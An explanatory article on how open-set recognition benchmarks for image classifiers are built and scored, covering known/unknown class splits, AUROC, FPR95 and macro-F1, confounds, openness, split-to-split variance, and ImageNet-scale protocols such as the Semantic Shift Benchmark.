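# Open-set recognition benchmarks for image classifiers: choosing known and unknown classes, and avoiding errors from cropping and resizing

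## What an open-set benchmark measures

In open-set recognition, a classifier has to label images of the classes it learned in training and reject images of any other class. An ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of its training classes, even if the image belongs to none of them. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) described almost all earlier recognition experiments as "closed set", because the training data covered every class in the test, and gave the first formal definition of the open-set task.

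A plankton classifier learns the categories that biologists have labelled, but the scanner also captures other organisms and non-target particles. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) simulates this with 22,753 images from the Baltic Sea. The classifier trains on ten of the 20 categories, and the other ten represent unseen plankton or non-target particles.

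An open-set benchmark simulates using a classifier on images that may belong to classes it wasn't trained on. The benchmark's images have true classes that are on record. Its builder decides which classes the classifier trains on, which other images go into the test, and how to turn the results into a score. Each decision can change the score even when the classifier stays the same.

### Six digits in training, ten in the test

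A classifier trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 can be tested on new images of all ten digits. The digits it learned to label are the known classes, and 6 to 9 are the unknown classes, whose images it should reject. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this split as its example, and the benchmark collection *OpenOOD* (2022) includes it as MNIST-6/4, with results averaged over five different choices of the six known digits. The terms have hardly changed since, and *SmoothOperator* (2026) still defines the test set as known and unknown images together, with no class in common.

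The classifier must now decide which known class fits each image best and whether any of them fits at all. To choose a class, the last layer of the network produces one raw number, called a logit, for each of the six known classes, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. There is no seventh probability for "none of these", so an image of a 7 might get 0.62 for the digit 1, 0.21 for the digit 2 and small probabilities for the others, and a closed-set classifier would call it a 1.

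Rejection needs a further number, the detection score, and a threshold to compare it with. The simplest detection score is the largest of the six probabilities. Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, write the usual rule as

$$
y^* = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i P(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } \max_i P(y_i \mid x) > \delta \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
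$$

where $x$ is the image, the $y_i$ are the known classes and $\delta$ is the threshold. With $\delta$ at 0.8, the classifier rejects the 7, whose best probability is 0.62. It labels a clear 3 that scores 0.98. It also rejects a badly written 3 that scores 0.70, and that is a mistake. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, count this among the weaknesses of thresholds: an image that differs only slightly from the training images can end up among the unknowns.

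The same rule works with other scores. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommend the largest logit instead of the largest probability, and some methods use a distance or the error in reconstructing the image. The direction of the scale also varies. In *Open Horizons* (2025), a high score means "unknown".

Softmax probabilities are a poor guide to how confident one should be in a prediction, but they can still help detect unknown inputs, because detection depends more on the order of the scores than on their size. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The same probabilities still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits usually scored even higher.

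### Where the unknown images come from

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways of turning a closed-set dataset into an open-set test. Class separation takes both known and unknown classes from one labelled dataset, for example by using six digits as known classes and the other four as unknown. Outlier addition trains the classifier on all classes of one dataset and adds images from another source, the outlier dataset, to the test set as unknowns. In one of the paper's tests, the network trains on all ten digits and is then tested on 10,000 digits mixed with 10,000 handwritten characters from various alphabets.

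Class separation keeps the unknown images in the same domain as the known ones, but someone has to choose how many classes are known and how many are unknown. Researchers summarise this choice in a figure called openness. Outlier addition allows a much wider variety of unknown images than a single dataset holds. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes a "standard-dataset" and a "cross-dataset" setting.

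Outlier addition came from out-of-distribution detection, a neighbouring field that looks for test inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the field's name. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, so the pair used existing public datasets as outliers. Other researchers then adopted this convenient solution.

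Researchers disagree about how much open-set recognition differs from out-of-distribution detection. Yang and colleagues list three differences. Open-set tests usually split one dataset, while out-of-distribution tests add several others. Open-set recognition discourages the use of extra data in training, while out-of-distribution methods may train on sample outliers. Out-of-distribution detection also covers more kinds of learning task. But they argue that both fields mostly tackle the same problem, detecting new classes. Vaze and colleagues distinguish the fields more sharply. They say that open-set recognition concerns only new classes, while out-of-distribution detection covers every kind of change in the data, including changes in low-level image features.

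Experiments give some support to the first view. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found a strong correlation between the results. But the correlation is between methods' scores, and a method can do well on two benchmarks for different reasons. When interpreting an open-set score, it is safer to distinguish sharply between the two problems, because under a protocol designed to catch any change in the data, a method can also score well by detecting changes that have nothing to do with class.

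### The image sets

The same few datasets appear in almost every benchmark. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has the same ten digits in colour photographs of house numbers, 32 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles, also 32 pixels square. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes.

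ImageNet is a far larger database of photographs, best known in a version with 1,000 classes. TinyImageNet contains reduced-size images from 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images for each class. LSUN, the Large-scale Scene Understanding dataset, has a test set of 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of scene. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and it supplied the outliers in the test with 10,000 characters described above.

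Image sizes matter when a benchmark combines two datasets. A network for CIFAR-10 takes images 32 pixels square, so using a photograph from LSUN as an unknown requires either cropping out most of its area or shrinking it, which removes most of its detail.

### Three metrics

Suppose a small test has 20 known images and five unknown ones, and a higher detection score favours accepting an image as known. Eighteen of the known images score above 0.93, and the other two score 0.62 and 0.55. The unknown images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.30.

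AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random unknown one. This example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs to compare. The eighteen highest-scoring known images all score above all five unknowns, which gives 90 correctly ordered pairs. The known images at 0.62 and 0.55 each score above only the unknowns at 0.40 and 0.30, which adds four. The AUROC is therefore 94/100, or 0.94. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Neal and colleagues report 0.978 for the plain probability threshold on MNIST with six known digits, and 0.677 for the same method on CIFAR-10.

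FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the classifier accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Lower is better. In the small test, 95% of the 20 known images is 19, so the threshold must be just below 0.62, and the only known image rejected is the one that scored 0.55. Three of the five unknown images score above the threshold, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

The same set of scores can yield a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on crops of TinyImageNet photographs. The plain softmax probability reached an AUROC of 95.3% but still accepted 34.7% of the unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones. Their method raised AUROC by 3.8 points, to 99.1%, which could look like a minor improvement on its own, but it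 also cut FPR95 to 4.3%.

Neither figure depends on whether the classifier labels an image of a 3 as a 3. Neal and colleagues therefore report ordinary accuracy on the known classes alongside AUROC. They prefer AUROC to a combined figure because nobody knows at training time how common unknown images will be, which makes any single threshold arbitrary.

Macro-F1 combines the two decisions. The F1-score for one class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of images of the class that get the right label, FP the number of images of other classes that wrongly get this label, and FN the number of images of the class that get another label. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all known classes and "unknown", which counts as one class. Yoshihashi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 and average over eleven classes, the ten digits and "unknown".

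A test with six images can show how an open-set benchmark works. It has two images each of the digits 0 and 1, which are the known classes, and two of the digit 7, which is unknown. The classifier labels both images of a 0 correctly. It labels one image of a 1 correctly and rejects the other. It rejects one image of a 7 and labels the other a 1.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
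| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Macro-F1 is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3, about 0.67. If the threshold is lowered until the classifier rejects nothing, and both 7s are classified as 1s, F1 for class 1 rises to 0.67, F1 for "unknown" drops to zero, and macro-F1 falls to 0.56. AUROC stays the same because the detection scores haven't changed. Macro-F1 also varies with the proportion of unknown images in the test set, even when the classifier and threshold are fixed.

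### Confounds

All three metrics start with two sets of images, one labeled "known" and the other "unknown". The calculation is the same regardless of why a method scores the two sets differently.

Suppose the known classes are the digits 0 to 5, and the unknown digits, 6 to 9, were scanned on a worse machine, so that all the unknown images are noisier than the known ones. A short program could then score each image by how little its neighbouring pixels differ. Every known image would score higher than every unknown one, giving an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of zero, even though the program cannot tell a 2 from a 5. If all ten digits were rescanned on one machine, the AUROC would drop to near chance.

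The noise in this example is a confound. A confound is a difference between known and unknown test images, other than their class, that lets a method tell them apart. A network's detection score may respond to both noise and shape, and the benchmark result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Researchers call a change in the classes a semantic shift, and a change in the look of the images, such as their style, a covariate shift. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard large benchmarks mix the two. For a network trained on ImageNet, scenes from the Places dataset differ from the training data in both ways. Outlier addition makes this mixing likely, because two datasets rarely share cameras, subjects and processing, and resizing can add noise. Class separation removes the most obvious differences between sources, though two classes in one dataset may still differ in background or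 colour.

Whether a detector should respond to noise depends on how it will be used. Yang and colleagues note that image classifiers should normally keep working when only the look of the images changes, but they accept that in some high-risk uses, such as medical images, a system should refuse anything that departs from its training data. A noise detector might be useful there, but it would still be wrong to report its results as recognition of new classes.

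Some evidence suggests that open-set scores follow how well a network has learned its known classes. Vaze and colleagues trained three methods on the usual small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. The unknown images in those tests came mostly from the same dataset as the known ones, so the finding may not hold when the unknown images come from another dataset. A better network may also be better at picking up incidental differences. A higher open-set score could therefore reflect better recognition of new classes or better detection of some other difference between the known and unknown images.

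## Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes

Neal and colleagues introduced the usual class-separation protocol for small images in 2018 to evaluate their own method. In a survey of the field at the end of 2023, Sun and Dong compared 34 methods on some or all of the protocol's six tests.

### The recipe

For CIFAR-10, the researcher draws six of the ten classes at random as the known classes and trains a network on only their training images, 5,000 per class. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so the network then scores 6,000 known images and 4,000 unknown ones. The researcher computes the AUROC on all 10,000 images and the accuracy on the known ones, then repeats the training and testing with four more random draws and reports the averages.

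MNIST and SVHN use the same six-to-four split. Neal and colleagues also wanted tests in which the unknown classes outnumber the known ones, and they built three:

- In CIFAR+10, the known classes are the four CIFAR-10 classes that aren't animals: airplane, automobile, ship and truck. The unknown images come from ten animal classes drawn at random from CIFAR-100.
- CIFAR+50 has the same four known classes and takes 50 classes from CIFAR-100.
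- The TinyImageNet test has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones.

Later papers don't always run the same tests under these names. Neal and colleagues shrank the TinyImageNet pictures to 32 pixels square, while *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) uses them at 64 pixels square, which gives the network four times as many pixels. Sun and Dong's survey describes CIFAR+10 as having all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and drawing the unknown ones from anywhere in CIFAR-100. That would be a different test, with cats and dogs among the known classes and possibly buses among the unknown ones. Anyone copying a CIFAR+10 score from another paper should first check how many known classes it used.

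### Openness

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, give the formula for openness as follows and credit it to Scheirer and colleagues' paper of 2013:

$$
\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}
$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{test}}$ the number in the test, and $N_{\text{target}}$ the number the classifier has to recognise. In the recipe above, the target classes are the same as the training classes. A split into six known and four unknown classes then has an openness of 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%. Openness is zero with no unknown classes and approaches 100% as their number grows.

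The openness value depends on which classes count as targets. If all ten classes in the test count, the same split has an openness of 1 − √(12/20), or 22.5%. Neal and colleagues in effect count them all, because they define openness as 1 − √(K/M), where K is the number of known classes and M is the number of classes in the test. They cite the same 2013 paper for this definition. The table gives both openness values for all six tests, along with the AUROC that Neal and colleagues measured for the plain softmax threshold.

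| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness, targets = known | Openness, targets = all | AUROC, softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 0.978 |
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 0.677 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% | 0.816 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% | 0.805 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% | 0.577 |

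Both versions of the openness formula rank tests in the same order, because both depend only on the share of test classes that are known. Sixty known classes out of a hundred give the same openness as six out of ten. But the two versions give different values, so 13.4% in one paper and 22.5% in another may come from identical tests.

Openness is a poor guide to difficulty. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same openness, but their scores range from 0.978 down to 0.677. CIFAR+50 is more open than TinyImageNet but far easier. The openness formula uses only the numbers of classes, so it does not account for how similar the classes look, which *Class Anchor Clustering* notes also affects difficulty.

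There is also a mathematical reason why the number of unknown classes matters so little to AUROC. Each unknown image in the comparison belongs to one of the unknown classes, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$
\text{AUROC} = \sum_u w_u \, \text{AUROC}_u
$$

Here $w_u$ is the share of unknown images that belong to class $u$, and $\text{AUROC}_u$ is the AUROC when $u$ is the only unknown class. If frogs alone would give 0.80 and cats alone 0.60, equal numbers of each give 0.70. Adding more classes from the same pool makes the average steadier, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fall. Consistent with this, going from 10 to 50 unknown classes lowered the softmax threshold's AUROC by 0.011. When Vaze and colleagues went from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown classes, performance dropped by only about 0.6%, roughly a tenth of the drop from choosing unknown classes closer in meaning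 to the known ones.

Openness also leaves out the number of unknown images, which affects macro-F1. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so if a test uses all of them, CIFAR+10 has 1,000 unknown images and CIFAR+50 has 5,000, alongside 4,000 known images in both. Sun and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.701 for the softmax threshold on CIFAR+10 and 0.637 on CIFAR+50. Some of that drop may come from the larger number of unknown images.

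The same problem affects graphs that plot F1 against openness. Sun and colleagues take 15 known classes from CIFAR-100 and raise the number of unknown classes from 15 to 85, which moves openness from 18% to 49%. The simpler methods' scores fall quickly. But each class has 100 test images, so the number of unknown images also rises from 1,500 to 8,500, while the number of known images stays at 1,500. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, a researcher would have to keep the total number of unknown images fixed while adding unknown classes.

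### What else changes in CIFAR+10

In Neal and colleagues' results, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 are easier than CIFAR-10. All four methods they compared scored between 0.12 and 0.16 higher on CIFAR+10 than on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm and Inter-Class Separation* (2022) nevertheless presents CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 as ways to make CIFAR-10 more challenging.

The most likely reason is the choice of classes. A random CIFAR-10 split can make cats known and dogs unknown, or trucks known and automobiles unknown. In CIFAR+10, every known image shows a vehicle and every unknown image shows an animal, so no unknown class closely resembles a known one. Neal and colleagues separated the two groups to avoid overlap between known and unknown classes. This is sensible, but it also means that a method could do well by telling vehicles from animals in general, or by recognizing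 their usual backgrounds, such as sky behind airplanes and water behind ships.

The known and unknown images also come from two datasets, so CIFAR+10 isn't strictly class separation. The risk is smaller than with most pairs of datasets because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size, and the same research group chose the pictures in both from one large pool of small web photographs. Even so, if a method improves on CIFAR+10 but not on CIFAR-10, it's hard to know why, because the numbers of known and unknown classes, the similarity between them and the source of the images all differ.

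A cleaner test of how the number of unknown classes affects results would keep the four vehicle classes as known and draw 5, 10, 20 and then 40 unknown animal classes from CIFAR-100, with the same total number of unknown images each time.

### How much the draw matters

There are 210 ways to choose six known classes out of ten. In 112 of the possible CIFAR-10 splits, either "cat" or "dog" is known and the other is unknown. Because cats and dogs look similar, some splits are harder than others, and a paper that averages results over five splits covers at most five of the 210. TinyImageNet allows about 1.6 × 10²⁷ splits, and some of them will make one dog breed known and a similar breed unknown.

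Neal and colleagues report standard deviations over their five splits. For AUROC on CIFAR-10, these range from 0.038 to 0.044 depending on the method. Their own method averages 0.699 and the plain softmax threshold averages 0.677, so the improvement is about half a standard deviation. On MNIST, where every method does well on nearly every split, the standard deviations are only 0.004 to 0.006.

Sun and colleagues ran five methods on five of these tests and measured macro-F1. Their own method, CGDL, describes each known class by a bell-shaped distribution and rejects images that fall far from all of these distributions. CGDL came first on three tests. GDFR, a method from 2020, came second on one of these, and CROSR came second on the other two. CROSR, by Yoshihashi and colleagues, also uses how well the network can reconstruct an image.

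| Test | CGDL | Second-best method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.837 ± 0.055 | GDFR, 0.821 ± 0.021 | 0.016 |
| SVHN | 0.776 ± 0.040 | CROSR, 0.753 ± 0.019 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.695 ± 0.013 | CROSR, 0.684 ± 0.005 | 0.011 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations, which describe how far single runs lie from the average. Dividing a standard deviation by √5 gives the standard error of the average. Combining the standard errors of two methods gives the standard error of the gap between their averages, provided that their runs are independent. On MNIST, the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 0.026. The standard error is about 0.020 on SVHN and 0.006 on CIFAR+50, so the gaps there are 1.2 and 1.8 times their standard errors. With only five runs for each method, a convincing gap should be well over twice its standard error, and none of these three gaps is that large.

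CGDL's lead over the plain softmax threshold, however, is at least 2.7 standard errors on all five tests and more than eight on CIFAR+50. These results support the claim that CGDL beats the baseline, but they don't show which of the newer methods is best.

Yoshihashi and colleagues followed Neal and colleagues' protocol and compared their results with the published ones. They scored 0.991 ± 0.004 on MNIST, against the published 0.988 ± 0.004, and 0.899 ± 0.018 on SVHN, against 0.910 ± 0.010. They acknowledge that their improvements lie within the error bars and claim only to perform on a par with the earlier method or slightly better, which seems right.

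The draw of classes may not be the only source of spread, because each run also trains a new network from a new random start. In CIFAR+50, the four known classes are fixed, and the 50 unknown classes are animals from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in twenty groups of five, nine of which contain animals and one people, so it has exactly 50 animal classes if people count as animals. All five runs would then use the same classes. Yet Sun and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.056 there for OpenMax, a method that estimates a probability for "unknown" from an image's distance to the average of each known class. Unless their choice of classes differed in some way, this spread came from training or from the way OpenMax sets its probabilities.

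### Comparing methods on the same splits

When two methods run on the same five splits, comparing them split by split largely cancels out the differences between the splits. Suppose method A has AUROCs of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, and method B has 0.64, 0.67, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.80 on the same splits, in the same order. The averages are 0.70 and 0.72, and each method has a standard deviation of more than 0.06. Based on the averages and standard deviations alone, the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.041 and looks like noise.

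Split by split, however, B wins every time, by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. These five differences have a standard deviation of only 0.007, and their average has a standard error of 0.003. The gap is now more than six times its standard error. The formula for the variance of a difference shows why:

$$
\text{Var}(B - A) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)
$$

When two methods are tested on the same splits, a hard split lowers both scores, so their covariance is large and most of the variance in the difference between them cancels out. If each method is tested on its own random splits, the covariance is zero on average, and the difference carries the full variance of both scores. Overlapping error bars therefore don't prove that two methods are equally good. If Sun and colleagues ran every method on the same five splits, comparing the scores split by split could show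 a clearer winner than the averages do.

Many comparisons don't use the same splits for every method. Sun and Dong copied the scores for the 34 methods in their survey from the original papers or from papers that cite them. Yoshihashi and colleagues likewise compared their results with published averages. If each group draws its own splits, one method may get easier splits than another, and readers can't tell from the averages.

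*Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) lists the class numbers of its splits and calls for later work to use predefined ones. Its text names the four vehicle classes as the known classes in the CIFAR+ tests, but the table captions call the known classes animals. A list of class numbers is better than a description because readers can use it to check which is right.

In a master's project at the University of Zurich, *Open-Set Recognition: Modular Framework Expansion and Benchmarking*, Qin and Zhao (2025) point out that early papers often defined their own splits, which makes direct comparison difficult. They added configurable splits to OpenOSR, an open-source package for open-set experiments. The user sets the number of known and unknown classes and a random seed, and the same seed produces the same split each time. Publishing the class lists is still worthwhile because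 another program may produce a different split from the same seed.

Their package can also set aside a third group, which they call negative classes. Training on images from these classes can help a classifier learn to reject images that belong to no known class. Such a group would also be useful for choosing a method's settings. Neal and colleagues chose one of OpenMax's settings by searching for the highest AUROC, which can't be computed without unknown images. If those images come from the test set, the method has an advantage that it wouldn't have in use. A separate group of classes avoids this, though a dataset with ten classes has few to spare.

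The builder of a new benchmark should draw the splits once, publish the class lists, run every method on every split, and report the result of each run. On MNIST, where training takes little compute, the builder could use all 210 possible splits, so the results wouldn't depend on which ones were drawn.

### Little room left at the top

Scores on these tests have risen a great deal since Neal and colleagues' paper. The next table compares the AUROC of OpenMax, a 2016 method, with the best AUROC that Sun and Dong found for each test by the end of 2023.

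| Test | OpenMax | Best by end of 2023 | Left to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SVHN | 0.894 | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.817 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.796 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.576 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

These scores date from 2023 and earlier, and the records may well be higher now. But AUROC cannot exceed 1, so newer methods can gain at most 0.001 on MNIST. The standard deviations Neal and colleagues found on MNIST were several times larger than that. Spreads shrink as scores approach 1, but a ranking of the top methods on MNIST would still depend on which few images each one gets wrong. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet leave more room for improvement.

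Part of the rise comes from newer networks and better training rather than better ways of detecting unknown classes. OpenMax ran on a plain convolutional network, while five of the six best scores come from ResNets or transformers, which are larger and more recent. Sun and Dong also list an ordinary classifier with an improved training procedure that scores 0.910 on CIFAR-10, where Neal and colleagues got 0.677 from an ordinary classifier in 2018.

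The ranking of methods also changes from one test to another, even among plain convolutional networks. The 2021 methods PROSER and CAC swap places: PROSER leads on CIFAR-10 by 0.891 to 0.803, and CAC leads on TinyImageNet by 0.772 to 0.693. The metric can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, CGDL has a higher AUROC than GDFR in the survey, 0.903 to 0.831, but in Sun and colleagues' own experiment GDFR has the higher macro-F1, 0.700 to 0.655. These figures come from different experiments, so the metric may not be the only cause.

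High scores on TinyImageNet need to be checked for pretraining on ImageNet, the source of its pictures. Many researchers start from a network pretrained this way, which means it has already been trained on labelled pictures of all 180 "unknown" classes. Benchmark builders should either forbid this pretraining or report those results separately.

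## Choosing unknown classes at ImageNet scale

A random split of CIFAR-10 leaves to chance whether the classifier must tell cats from dogs. ImageNet has enough classes that a benchmark builder can deliberately choose unknown classes that are near the known ones or far from them. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, from "animal" down to "dog" and individual breeds. This hierarchy provides a ready-made measure of distance between classes.

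### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test only for new classes. Its largest part uses all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, as known classes. The unknown classes come from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version of the full database with about 11,000 classes, after removing the known ones.

The distance between two classes is the length of the path that joins them in the hierarchy. For each candidate class $u$, the researchers add up its distances to all the known classes:

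$$
D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u, k)
$$

They then sort the candidates by this total. The hard split has 1,000 classes that are close to the known ones, and the easy split has 1,000 that are far away. Each split has 50,000 test images, as many as the known classes have.

This total hardly depends on the nearest known class, which is often the one that causes confusion. Suppose there are four known classes, each five steps from a shared node. One candidate is two steps from that node, so it is seven steps from every known class and its total is 28. Another candidate is a direct subclass of one known class, so it is one step from that class and 11 steps from each of the other three, and its total is 34. The higher total makes the subclass count as the easier unknown, although every picture of it also shows a known class.

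The benchmark also has three smaller parts, meant to settle what counts as a class. Suppose a classifier has learned from pictures of Labradors and British Shorthair cats, and someone shows it a poodle. If the classes are breeds, the poodle is unknown. If they are species, it's a dog and therefore known. Two training classes can't settle the matter, but a hundred bird species leave little doubt that the classes are species. Vaze and colleagues therefore use datasets of birds (CUB), cars (Stanford Cars) and aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft), and each has its own measure of similarity:

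- For birds, the dataset records how often each species shows each of 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill. An unknown species is hard if its attributes closely match those of its most similar known species.
- For aircraft, a hard unknown belongs to the same family as a known class, such as the Airbus A330. A medium one shares only the manufacturer, and an easy one shares neither.
- For cars, a hard unknown has the same make, model and body type as a known class but a different year.

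The table shows the number of classes in each part and the AUROC of a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) when its largest logit is used as the detection score. For birds and aircraft, the last column combines the medium and hard classes.

| Dataset | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 | 0.940 | 0.822 |
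| Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 0.787 | 0.728 |

Within each row, the network and the known classes stay the same, so the drop of 6 to 12 points comes from the choice of unknown images.

### Three protocols with negative classes

In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) take all their classes from ImageNet-1K and group them by WordNet parent. They also set aside negative classes for training.

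| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

In P1, the unknown classes are far from the known ones, and a method could do well by separating animals from objects. In P2, known and unknown images share features such as fur. In P3, the known, negative and unknown classes all come from the same parent categories, so broad differences help little. The negative classes are either similar to the known classes or fall between the known and unknown ones, because earlier work found that distant negatives help little. The unknown classes never appear in training or validation. Each class has 50 test images.

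The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in three ways. The plain version was trained only on known classes. The second tre 
ats all negative images as one extra class. The third, entropic open-set loss, has no extra class, and its training target for a negative image is an equal probability for every known class, which is 1/116 each for the 116 dog classes of P1.

The next table shows the share of known images that each network accepts and labels correctly when the threshold lets through 10% of the unknown images.

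| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 54.9% | 44.3% | 54.0% |
| Negatives as one extra class | 51.9% | 33.9% | 54.3% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 66.7% | 47.6% | 56.8% |

Both ways of using negatives beat plain training when the images to reject came from the negative classes, but most of that advantage disappeared on classes the network had never seen. There, the entropic loss still gained 12 points on P1, but only about three on P2 and P3. These are single figures without a measure of spread. A benchmark that used the same classes for training negatives and test unknowns would make both methods look much better at rejecting new classes than they are.

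Part of the gain on P1 may also have come from when training stopped. Palechor and colleagues used the known and negative validation images to pick the best epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images). For plain training on P1, this was epoch 20 of 120, when the network reached 66.4%, almost the same as with the entropic loss after all 120 epochs. The entropic loss reached 68.3% at its own best epoch. Comparisons should therefore use the same stopping rule for every method.

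The number of known classes also changes across the three protocols, so they don't isolate the effect of distance. Isolating it requires keeping the known classes fixed and varying only the unknown ones, as the Semantic Shift Benchmark does.

### Accuracy on known classes and open-set scores

Vaze and colleagues measured the 0.95 correlation between accuracy and AUROC on small images. They repeated the comparison on ImageNet with five families of networks, from the older VGG to vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard split and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both.

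They also changed how they trained one small network on TinyImageNet. After 100 epochs with basic settings, it had an accuracy of 64.3% and an AUROC of 0.696. They then trained it for 600 epochs with a better learning-rate schedule, stronger random changes to the training images and label smoothing, which sets the training targets below full certainty. With the same network and detection rule, accuracy rose to 84.2% and AUROC to 0.830.

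This makes many published comparisons hard to trust. The usual softmax baseline on TinyImageNet, Neal and colleagues' 0.577, comes from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Their own method scored 0.586. When Vaze and colleagues used the new recipe for both, the baseline reached 0.827 and Neal and colleagues' method only 0.626, although Vaze and colleagues could improve only the last stage of that method's training. ARPL+CS, a leading method from 2021, rose from its published score of 0.782 to 0.825 with the new recipe, while the plain network, using its largest logit to detect unknown classes, scored 0.830.

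A paper that trains its own method for 600 epochs but copies the 2018 baseline's result could report a 25-point gain that comes entirely from the training recipe. A fair comparison uses the same network, training time and tuning effort for every method, and reports accuracy on the known classes alongside the AUROC.

The correlation is imperfect. In the TinyImageNet experiment, one change raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2, while a later one raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6. On Palechor and colleagues' P1, the plain network was slightly less accurate at epoch 20 than at epoch 120 (66.7% against 67.8%) but much better at rejecting unknown images.

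*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) later tested 26 ImageNet networks on a new set of unknown images. More accurate networks rejected more unknowns with the plain softmax score, but this relation disappeared when each network used its best detection method. For example, among networks without extra training data, the average FPR95 of ConvNeXt-B (84.4% accuracy) and EfficientNet-B0 (77.7%) differed by 7.3 points with the softmax score, but by only 2.7 points with the best method for each.

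In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues argue, against Vaze and colleagues, that one can do better than a good closed-set classifier. Their method, PostMax, leaves the network unchanged. It divides the largest logit by the magnitude of the feature vector (the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits) and converts the result into a probability. On Hiera-H, a recent transformer, with unknown images from OpenImage-O, PostMax reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the softmax score and 0.80 for the largest logit. All three use the same network and predicted labels, so accuracy on the known classes can't explain the difference.

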